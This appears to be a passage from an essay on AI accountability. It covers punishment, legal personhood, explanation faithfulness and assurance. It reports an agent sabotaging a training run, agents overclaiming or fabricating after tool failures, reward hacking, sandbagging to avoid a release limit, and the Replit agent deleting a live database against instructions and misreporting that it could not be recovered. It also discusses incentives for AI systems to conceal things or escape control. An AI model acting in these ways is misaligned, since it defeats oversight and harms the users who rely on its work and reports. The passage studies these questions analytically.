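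Whether an AI system has the standing to be held to account depends on other people. Nguyen and colleagues follow the philosopher John Searle in comparing accountability to a company directorship, which an institution has to confer and which expertise alone does not bring. Leibo and colleagues add that the entity needs a stable name and address so that others can find it and enforce consequences. In 2025 the Albanian government announced that an AI system called Diella would be its minister for public procurement. Ministers are the textbook example of accountable officials, but the title did not make Diella answerable to parliament. The decree appointing the government made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running the system.

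The dispute over whether an AI system can be held to account is mostly about whether it can have something to lose. A legislature could give a system legal standing, and engineers are already improving agents' memory.

### Punishing something that feels nothing

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that an AI system cannot be held to account. On his view, holding someone responsible for an atrocity means treating them as a possible target of punishment. A machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished, so it is not responsible, whatever it decided. Engineers could try to build a machine that does suffer, but Sparrow thinks this would defeat the purpose of using robots in war, since such a machine would deserve as much protection as the soldiers it replaced. The same dilemma arises outside war. If a lender's AI system could be punished in Sparrow's sense, the lender would have to ask whether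 it is acceptable to switch the system off when a better one becomes available.

One objection to holding an AI system to account is that it cannot be punished. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The objection is too strong if it assumes that punishment requires pain. Someone born unable to feel pain can still be punished with prison, because she wants to be elsewhere. Punishment requires a target that cares about something the body holding it to account can take away. It is harder to say whether anything can care without having experiences.

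The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that an AI system cannot be held to account. She compares algorithms to the zombies of thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but have no inner life. She says that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is. For a system that feels nothing, a value is only an item on a list with a number attached, so the system cannot act for moral reasons. Her objection is therefore about whether a system can understand reasons as well as whether it can be punished. A critic could reply that people judge harms they have never suffered, such as losing a child, and learn about them from others. Véliz can answer that these people have at least suffered something, which gives them a starting point that the system lacks.

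Leibo and colleagues would set the question of consciousness aside. They complain that people treat the possibility of consciousness as enough to start a debate about AI rights, but demand impossible proof before assigning AI responsibilities. There is a good reason for the difference, though. If a system might suffer, treating it gently does little harm compared with mistreating one that does suffer. But its victims may lose their claim against someone who could have answered for the harm if we wrongly treat the system as a responsible party.

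*'Hard AI Crime'* (2024) argues that some advanced agents could plausibly satisfy both elements of a crime, the prohibited act and the intent. The obstacle to punishing them is culpability. Pure retributivists think blameworthiness is what justifies punishment. Others justify punishment by its benefits but still hold that it must not exceed what the offender deserves, which rules out any punishment for an AI system that deserves no blame.

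Nguyen and colleagues reason that an AI system cannot be sanctioned because it cannot understand or feel consequences. The AI professionals they interviewed often said flatly that a system cannot be sanctioned. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". A company cannot be jailed either, but courts regularly fine companies. The lack of feeling therefore rules out, at most, moral punishment and prison.

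### Predicting a loss and bearing it

An AI system can take consequences into account without feeling anything. DeBardeleben's agent, which has to make a failed physics simulation finish, may correctly predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will hide an error in the model. It may loosen the tolerance anyway if its objective gives enough reward for finishing. Better prediction would make the agent more competent and could help it find shortcuts whose harm appears later, but it would not give the agent a future of its own to protect, as a scientist has.

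*'Hard AI Crime'* suggests using such predictions for deterrence without blame. An agent that weighs costs against benefits could be deterred without feeling fear if it were made to count legal penalties as costs. Suppose a trading agent can earn 1 million euros by manipulating a market, and the fine is 5 million. If regulators catch one manipulation in ten, the expected fine is 500,000 euros and manipulation is still profitable. If they catch three in ten, the expected fine rises to 1.5 million and the agent stops.

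The fine would deter the agent, but only because engineers put it into the agent's objective. They could instead have forbidden the manipulation or blocked the trades. An agent that treats the fine as a price might also find it more profitable to lower the chance of detection than to stop the manipulation. And if regulators do impose the fine, the trading firm pays it rather than the agent that predicted the loss.

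Retraining a system after a failure does not make it bear the loss either. When a tribunal orders a doctor to retrain, it has heard her explanation and found it inadequate. She loses income and reputation while she retrains, and she knew beforehand that this could happen. Engineers who retrain a model are repairing a product. They need not have asked the model for an explanation, and it is doubtful that the change makes anything worse for it.

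For Kun, however, sanctions are only a tool, and the goal of accountability is to steer future conduct. Engineers can steer an AI system by changing it directly, but the forum usually can't. The loan applicant, the ombudsman and the court have no access to the lender's model, so they need a way to make the lender change it. If the goal is to steer conduct, the sanction has to fall on whoever has the power to retrain the system.

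### Accountable but not responsible

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reached a different conclusion in 2004 because they required less of an accountable agent. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no feelings, intentions or free will. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog that saves a missing person's life while treating the search as a game. They consider the dog the source of something good, though not morally responsible for the rescue.

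This is the basis of their view that a system can be accountable without being responsible. When an agent does harm, people can monitor and modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it without a backup. These measures resemble the correction, imprisonment and execution of human offenders. One advantage of this approach is that people can say a system did something bad, and deal with it, without first finding a person to blame.

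In Bovens's terms, however, this is control, not accountability. The dog does not explain or justify the rescue to anyone, and people can disconnect a program without a forum hearing its account. Floridi and Sanders show that a system without a mind can be the right place to look for a fault and the right thing to change, but not that it can answer for what it does. Much of their disagreement with Sparrow and Véliz is over what the word "accountability" means.

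### What companies prove

Companies offer a stronger argument that AI systems can be held to account, because companies answer to courts even though they have no feelings. People can sue a corporation even though, in a quip usually attributed to the eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow, it has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked.

List argues that well-organised groups are agents in their own right. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its goals and beliefs, and if our best explanations require us to treat the firm as an agent, we have reason to think it is one. A firm can also choose something that none of its members want, as the lender's committee did when it installed its system. When nobody in a company deserves the full blame for a harm, we can hold the company responsible for the rest.

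List holds that an entity must meet his three conditions to be responsible, and that a gap in responsibility is not enough to show that it does. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the damage it causes, even when no human is to blame. He thinks that some companies do meet the conditions, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what is permissible, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons. If an organisation made of people and procedures can meet the conditions, he sees no reason why an electronic system could not do so in principle. He adds that a company can be viewed as an artificial intelligence built out of people.

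The example of companies shows that an accountable entity need not have feelings. It is weaker evidence that accountability can work when nobody involved has feelings, because a company answers through people who can be questioned, and sanctions work because they eventually affect people who care about money and their careers. If a court wants to know why a company ignored a safety warning, it can summon employees, who can go to prison for lying. If it fines the company, the shareholders lose money and may dismiss the managers. A director who behaved badly can be banned from running companies.

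Referees of List's paper raised part of this objection, suggesting that a company responds to reasons only because its members do. List replies that the company's response matters, not how it is produced, and that a machine could produce one differently. This reply is fair about conversation but less persuasive about sanctions, because an AI system has no members to whom a loss can pass. If the system has an owner, a fine can reach the owner, but it then deters the owner rather than the system. If it has no owner, taking its money compensates the victims but deters nobody, unless the system has been built to mind losing it.

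List's practical proposal is more cautious than his philosophy. He would license autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. He also suggests requiring assets or insurance, and making owners or operators strictly liable where a genuinely responsible system is unrealistic. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability fills a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group that accepts it responsible. This warning is useful because a contract can name a representative without making that representative the right one to answer.

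### Legal personhood as a device

The law can decide whether an AI system is a legal person without settling the philosophical question of what an AI system is. A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties, so that it can, for example, own property, make contracts and be sued. New Zealand gave this status to the Whanganui River in 2017 without claiming that the river was conscious.

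In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its position and said legal personality for AI systems was unnecessary. Idaho and Utah have since ruled it out by statute.

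Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, revived the proposal in a more flexible form. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An AI agent could make contracts and be sanctioned without having a vote or a right to life. Lawmakers would ask which duties are useful to assign to which systems, and would not need to discover what the systems really are.

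Their central example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it harms someone, and there is nobody to sue. They find a precedent in maritime law, which allows a claimant to sue a ship. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner does not appear, sell it to pay the claim. Maritime courts developed this procedure because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind other companies. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or suspend its registration, and the companies that supply AI models could refuse to serve unregistered agents.

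The ship is a good precedent for compensating people when the owner is out of reach, but it has advantages that software lacks. It is valuable, cannot be copied, and must eventually enter a port. Its owner usually wants it back, so arresting it brings someone to court. Leibo and colleagues recognise the copying problem and compare it to the use of "phoenix companies", where owners close a company to escape its debts and then open a similar one. They suggest permanent identities, deposits that an agent forfeits after a violation, and records of which agent created which. These measures would work best when an agent depends on a few large model providers. An agent running on a downloaded model could avoid them until it needed a bank or a registered business partner.

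A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues reject this as insufficient because owners die, disappear or hide. Death is the weakest of these reasons, because an owner's property passes to an estate and then to heirs, so somebody could inherit the duty to supervise the agent or shut it down. Anonymous operators are a real problem, but drivers who flee an accident create a similar one. In Britain, a body funded by motor insurers compensates the victims of untraced drivers, which doesn't require making the car a legal person.

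### Five million in harm and 100,000 to pay for it

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that making an AI system a legal person could shield the humans behind it from liability. They pointed to the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to support the price of tin and collapsed in 1985 with huge debts. The council was a legal person, and the English courts held that its member states did not have to pay its debts.

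Suppose a company sets up an AI agent as a separate legal person to manage chemical deliveries and gives it 100,000 euros. The agent sends incompatible chemicals to the same warehouse, where they start a fire that causes 5 million euros of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 100,000 euros and bear the remaining 4.9 million themselves. The company loses the 100,000 euros it gave the agent and can set up another one.

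The arrangement also affects what the company does before the fire. Suppose the agent earns 90,000 euros a year and such an accident has a 2% chance each year. A safeguard that costs 30,000 euros a year would halve the risk.

| Euros per year | No safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 0 | 30,000 |
| Expected harm to everyone | 100,000 | 50,000 |
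| Net result for everyone | −10,000 | +10,000 |
| Expected loss to the company, if liability stops at 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Net result for the company | +88,000 | +59,000 |

Running the agent is worthwhile overall only with the safeguard, but the company does better without it. If the company were liable for the whole 5 million, its own result would match the net result for everyone, and it would buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance for 5 million could have the same effect if the insurer charged less for a safer agent.

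Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an AI agent might do. The name comes from Roman law, where a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, the *peculium*, and the owner's liability was limited to its value. If the required amount is close to the possible harm, a digital peculium protects victims. If it is far lower, say 100,000 euros, it becomes the liability shield that Bryson and colleagues feared. Roman law did not always limit liability to the fund, since an owner who had authorised a particular deal could be liable for all of it.

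Businesses already use small companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man was injured by a New York taxi owned by a company with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. Carlton, a shareholder in the company, was behind ten such companies. The state's highest court held that splitting up a business like this was not enough to make him personally liable. Treating AI systems like companies would therefore carry over a known weakness of company law, and creating thousands of AI entities could cost an operator less than buying taxis.

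List is right that making an AI system a legal person need not release anyone else from liability, just as directors stay liable for their own wrongs. Whether it does depends on the statute that creates the status. If the law requires the company in the example to insure the agent or pay any damages the agent cannot, the victims are fully protected, and personhood adds little for them beyond a convenient name for the defendant. It could add more in the rare case where nobody can find an operator and the agent still has money.

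### Giving a system something to lose

Leibo and colleagues cite the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that AI systems should have some private-law rights because a system that owns property has something to lose and can therefore be deterred. Owning property would give a system the stake that DeBardeleben says is missing, but it could also lead to the resistance and concealment he warns about. In his view, sanctions would deter such a system only if they were reliable and did not give it new reasons to escape control.

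There is evidence of this danger, though it comes from artificial settings. DeBardeleben describes simulations, published by Anthropic in July 2026, in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. The agent had no property or legal rights to protect. If a system can obstruct a change simply because it disagrees with the aim, it seems unwise to also give it something to lose from future changes.

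People also hide mistakes to avoid punishment, and institutions have learned to allow for it. Under a confidential reporting programme in the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can avoid a penalty, because investigators would rather know about the error. But an AI system, unlike a pilot, could copy itself to another country or alter thousands of log entries in a minute. If it owned property, so that it had something to lose, it could also use that property to rent servers and pay people to help it.

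Leibo and colleagues want sanctions both to deter AI agents and to reform them, and they connect reform with *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to accept correction. These aims are in tension because deterrence works better the more an agent minds the sanction, while correction is safer the less it minds being changed. Designers could try to separate the two by letting an agent lose part of a spending budget while making it indifferent to retraining and shutdown. But an agent with almost any goal can achieve more with a larger budget, so it may still have a reason to hide anything that would lead to a cut. Small penalties keep this risk low but deter little. For powerful systems, it is safer to penalize the operator instead, because this doesn't give the operator a reason to make the system uncontrollable.

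### The wish to punish machines

Many people want to punish AI systems anyway. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 people in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant read about one harmful act in medicine or war. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI program, a robot or a human had committed it, and whether that agent was supervised or completely autonomous. Participants then rated the agent on four-point scales, on which the averages were:

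| Rating, from 0 to 3 | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserving of punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People were fairly willing to punish machines, even though they thought the machines barely knew what they were doing. People assigned somewhat more responsibility and punishment to autonomous agents than to supervised ones, and whether a machine had a body made little difference.

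Participants who read about a machine also rated, from −2 to 2, whether punishing it would achieve anything. On average they doubted that punishment would give the machine what it deserved (−0.89) or deter it (−0.75), though they thought the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They opposed giving machines assets (−0.96) or physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues treat as preconditions for civil and criminal liability. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, produced similar results.

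Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish AI systems but neither expect the punishment to work nor want to make it possible. This slightly overstates how much individuals contradict themselves. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines also tended to want more of it, with a correlation of 0.34, and a significant number wanted none. Some of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from averaging people who disagree, although Lima and colleagues say that most participants wanted some punishment despite its futility.

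Participants' belief that a machine could reform had no correlation with their wish to punish it (−0.02). This is evidence against reading "punish" as "fix", and against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that reform may be the crucial part of what people want. The study predates the chatbots that most people now use, and it did not record how participants imagined the machines. People who have argued with a fluent chatbot might now consider machines more aware.

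The results fit John Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to punish even when nobody deserves it, but they are no reason to put an AI system on trial to satisfy that wish. In Eng and Yam's experiments in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, people also blamed and punished machines for wrongdoing. They felt less satisfied that justice had been done than when the wrongdoer was human, so punishing a machine may not even comfort the victim.

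Participants in the survey by Lima and colleagues also judged that all the associated parties they were asked about, such as the manufacturer and the supervisor, were responsible and deserved punishment to a similar degree. Lima and colleagues therefore suggest making these parties jointly liable, so that a victim could claim from any of them. They leave open whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish the machine.

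## Whether an AI system can explain its own failures

An AI system might be able to tell people what went wrong even if punishing it would achieve nothing.

A good explanation has to accurately describe what produced the decision. If the lender's system refused the woman with the medical bankruptcy because of her postcode, an explanation that mentions only the bankruptcy misleads her, however sensible it sounds. The explanation also has to address her concern, which is why her illness made no difference. A list of two hundred weighted variables would not tell her that. It has to hold up under follow-up questions, such as whether the system would have approved her if the bankruptcy had been five years older. It should also identify something that somebody can change to correct the failure.

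An honest AI system may still be unable to explain its own failures. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system may faithfully report a mistaken judgment.

### Agents that can answer questions

Cranefield and Oren want to build software agents that give accounts, demand them from people and other agents, and learn from the exchange. They have listed the research problems but have not built such an agent. Baldoni and colleagues, whose work they discuss, have programmed agents that report unexpected events to one another so that the group can recover. But those agents share a view of the task, and Baldoni and colleagues assume that a single report settles the matter. Cranefield and Oren's agents would have different owners, goals and rules, and may need to argue about what happened.

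An agent that expects questions has to prepare for them. Before a task, it might choose a plan that includes keeping a log. During the task, it records a *trace* of the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, the reasons for its choice and the result. Afterwards it has to select what to report, because a human operator could not read the whole trace. An agent that asks others to account for their actions also needs judgment. A taxi that takes 25 minutes has not failed if the driver estimated 20 to 30, and even a late arrival may not be worth an inquiry. Inquiries also tend to create extra paperwork, so the agent should impose new checks only where they are needed.

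Their earthquake story shows how an exchange might go. In the information phase, the delivery robot gives the operator its planned route. In the debate phase, the operator asks why it did not take a more direct route, and the robot replies that a rescue robot was in the way. The operator checks this with the rescue robot, which was on a high-priority rescue. By asking further questions, the operator learns about the unmapped obstacle and the exact rule for aerial surveys, which allowed the robot to request one only if its mission had a priority above five and its map was at least a day old. In the judgment phase, the operator accepts the explanation, cuts the minimum map age to one hour and sends a large drone with the supplies.

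The robot retrieves the right records, answers "why" questions and identifies the rule that caused the delay. But it cannot justify the rule, because someone else decided that a day-old map was good enough. That person owes the injured people an explanation, and the operator can use the robot's answer to see where to look. The robot also does not decide whether its own excuse is acceptable.

Omissions are harder to explain. Later in the story, a mapping drone crashes in freezing weather because its battery check ignored temperature. The drone's records can show what the check included, but not why nobody thought of the cold. The likely reason is that the drone came from a warm country, but working that out requires knowing about its donor.

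The robot's answers are trustworthy because it follows explicit rules and keeps records as it acts. An agent built on a large language model may have no rule to cite. It generates its reasons as text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the calculation that produced the decision. Cranefield and Oren suggest using language models as advisers in the debate and judgment phases, but they list the models' tendency to make things up as a problem to solve first.

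### Stated reasons and actual causes

Researchers can test a model's stated reason for an answer without seeing inside the model. They add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, check whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions the addition.

In one 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations gave other reasons for choosing it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. It also describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning but still reach the right answer, without showing where they corrected it. A reader who checked the reasoning would conclude that the answer was wrong.

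In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which write out their working in a long *chain of thought* before they answer. The researchers put hints to the answer in the questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The rate varied with the kind of hint, and later papers summarise it differently. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives "as low as 25%" for some hints, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives less than 20%.

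Checking whether a model mentions a hint is a weak test of its explanation, because the model might mention the hint only to dismiss it. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore uses judges to assess whether the written reasoning relied on the hint to reach the answer.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, examined whether models' reasoning records a decision to tailor an answer to the user's views. They asked 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, about contested subjects such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. They also gave the models evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a set of emails. They counted how often an answer took the user's side and how often the reasoning stated an intention to tailor it.

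Some answers followed the user's view without the reasoning recording the decision to do so. On every model, these made up a larger share of all answers when the evidence of that view came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. Among only the answers that followed the user's view, the reasoning recorded the decision more often when the evidence was in the user's message, by between 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the view from raw material than when a summary stated it.

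This matters for agents, which get much of their information through tools. A lending agent might read in an email that a manager distrusts self-employed applicants, act on that, and leave no record of it. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help; it changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points. The exact rates are uncertain because another AI model judged the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher figures, though with the same pattern. Even when a model recorded a decision, the test cannot show that the decision caused its answer.

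### Changing the reasons a model gives

Whoever trains or configures a model can also change how it justifies its choices. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* three mid-sized models, meaning they gave them a small amount of extra training. They trained one version of each model on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and another on self-interested inversions of those rules. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas about keeping or revealing secrets. In one, an employee is using his employer's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The original Llama 3.2 model chose to reveal this because "Honesty is the best policy". The version trained on the inverted rules chose to claim that he was running a simulation, to protect his privacy and reputation.

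Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. The original Llama cited safety rules in 40% of its answers and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the inverted rules, it gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, in 85%. Pixtral did so in about 65%, while Qwen 3.5 still gave mostly moral reasons. The *system prompt*, the instructions a company places before a conversation, had an equally large effect. A prompt that stressed honesty and fairness produced moral reasons in all the sampled answers from every version of Llama. The opposite prompt led the original Llama to give self-interested reasons in 85%.

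Each of these percentages is based on about 20 answers, and a single AI model wrote the inverted rules, so the effect may partly reflect that model's style. But a forum that reads a model's reasons evidently needs to know how the model was trained and instructed.

The study did not test whether the reasons were the real causes of the choices. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this matters less for accountability, since a forum judges the explanation an actor offers and not processes that nobody can observe. They are only partly right, because a court also tries to find out whether a witness's explanation is true. The study's results give a reason to check, because the versions trained on inverted rules gave the most explicit and consistent justifications. A system can therefore answer many follow-up questions consistently and still give an unreliable account of what happened.

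### Reporting what happened

An agent should find it easier to say what it did than why, because a log of its actions is usually available. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with such logs. They asked agents running on 12 recent models to review sets of files, for example to check whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model could process all the files at once, and all the tools worked.

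The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as looking at a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming that the review was complete or not mentioning the missed files. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and checked which ones the agents reported.

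| The agent's review and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Looked at every file | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 77% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 42% |
| Missed files but claimed to have read them all | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap found the fewest defects, but their users knew that more checking was necessary. A manager who relied on a false claim of completeness might release the payments service. The study used demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so these rates do not apply to all agent work.

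Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Telling an evaluator that a tedious job is done takes less effort than doing it properly. Cranefield and Oren expect an agent to work harder at a task it may have to answer for, but an agent could also learn to write better reports about work it has not done.

Some false reports have a simpler remedy. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. They usually reported the failure honestly when the tool's response explicitly indicated it. Dishonest answers fell to roughly a tenth of their previous level when the instructions included one more sentence naming a failure state the agent could report.

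### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make honest reporting a separate skill. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce answers that earn a high numerical reward. The reward usually combines correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, so a model can sometimes score higher by looking successful than by admitting a problem.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for reporting it. Confidential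 reporting by pilots relies on a similar separation between information and penalties.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged them. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all such failures.

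*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is easier than defending a lie. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one scores better as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. A model that cheated can usually point to the evidence, which makes its admission easy to check.

The argument is weaker for failures that are hard to recognise. Suppose a judge would miss a subtle flaw 99 times in 100 but would misunderstand an honest description of it one time in ten. A model would then score better by not mentioning the flaw, so confession training could teach it to admit obvious cheating but omit subtler failures.

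OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to report doing so in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of failures that went unreported depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. OpenAI attributes most of the unreported failures to ambiguous instructions or to the model not detecting its mistake.

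In follow-up tests with an improved version, training made the model more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. An exception was *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. The model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the missed cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions people ask but not those "we did not know to ask for".

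Other researchers have used different training to get similar admissions. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), released shortly before OpenAI's work, trained models on 770 short exchanges in which a model gave a right or wrong answer to a school question and then said truthfully whether it had been right. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models trained this way also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Its own method puts the honest behaviour in an add-on that engineers switch off during the model's normal work, so training the add-on cannot make the main model worse.

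A model can also report bad habits it does not have. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models with questions about habits such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B falsely reported four traits it had not been trained to have, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. An investigator who treated every such report as true could waste time on faults the model does not have, or blame one of them for a failure and leave the real fault uncorrected.

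### The Replit apology

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding tools company. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, even though he had told it to make no further changes without permission.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run the command without permission and ignored his instructions. It wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing what looked like an empty database, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that he could not recover the data by rolling the project back to an earlier state, but he tried this and it worked.

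The admission was right about the most important facts, and it addressed Lemkin's concern. But there is no good evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion. People often say they panicked when they apologise, and a model trained on human writing could produce the phrase whatever the cause. The false statement about recovery was more serious, because Lemkin might have given up on data he could restore in minutes.

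Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He said Replit had started automatically separating development databases from live ones, and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. He also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may explain its mistake about recovery. Replit promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

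The agent's apology was more fluent than Masad's statement, but it did much less to answer for the deletion. Lemkin also needed to know why an agent told to change nothing could reach a live database. Replit had designed the product that way, so it owed him that explanation and could prevent a recurrence. A promise from the agent to be more careful would not have removed its ability to delete data. Even Replit's response was only partly a case of accountability, since Lemkin got it by complaining to a large audience online. A customer with few followers might have received only the agent's apology.

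### People invent reasons too

Human explanations are often unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right by almost four to one. None of them gave its position as the reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested that position had affected their choice. Few people could give an account of their choices if doing so required knowing the true causes.

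The possibility that an AI system's explanations are false is a weak reason to say it cannot give an account, because its claims can be checked against logs. Courts check what people say about their own motives in the same way, by comparing it with documents and other witnesses.

A person who gives reasons for a decision commits herself to applying them in later cases. If a loan officer says that she treats bankruptcies caused by illness more leniently, her colleagues can expect her to do so for the next applicant and challenge her if she does not. If a language model produces the same explanation for one applicant, it will usually not affect how the model treats the next, unless someone changes the model's instructions, its training or the records it can access.

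AI systems also have an advantage over people, because the lender can rerun their decisions as often as it likes. It cannot ask a loan officer to forget an application and decide it again without the bankruptcy. If the lender kept the exact version of the system and the original data, it could change one fact at a time and see which ones alter the result. That would answer the woman's question better than anything the system wrote about itself. But she cannot run the test herself, so she depends on the lender to run it and report the result truthfully.

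## Assurance and who signs for it

The woman who was refused a loan cannot rerun the lender's system, but an outsider with access to it could run the test for her and report the result. This work is called *assurance*, which means gathering and assessing evidence that a system meets stated requirements, so that others can rely on the claim. Accountants do it for company accounts, and inspectors for lifts and aircraft.

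### From a requirement to a signature

Assurance starts with a requirement precise enough to test. "The system must be fair" is too vague, but "the decision must not change when only the applicant's postcode changes" is precise enough. Someone then collects evidence and writes an argument that it shows the system meets the requirement. An independent assessor examines both and signs an opinion. After that, somebody has to keep checking the system, because next year's applicants may differ from those in the tests.

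Financial auditors can approve a company's accounts, approve them with stated exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they could not get enough evidence. Declining would often be the honest choice for someone auditing an AI system whose developer withholds its records.

In industries where accidents are rare but disastrous, assurance takes the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to argue that its own platform is safe, and following a list of rules is not enough, because the list might omit a danger particular to that platform.

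Suppose the lender wants its system to decide all loans of up to 10,000 euros for one year, with employees looking at a file only if the applicant complains. A short safety case might contain four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Judgment that no test settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores predict who will default | Repayment records of 20,000 past borrowers | New applicants will resemble past borrowers | How many reliable applicants the lender may refuse to avoid one default |
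| People bankrupted by illness get fair treatment | Default rates of 400 such borrowers and of other former bankrupts | If the rates match, the same score means the same risk | Whether people who pose the same risk should get the same treatment |
| Employees can correct errors | They found 170 of 200 errors planted in test files | Real errors resemble planted ones | Whether missing 15% is acceptable to the people affected |
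| The lender will notice if the system gets worse | Monthly comparisons of predicted and actual defaults | Defaults appear early enough to act on | Who may suspend the system and give up the business |

An assessor should be suspicious of the first row. The lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, so those records can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accepting the losses.

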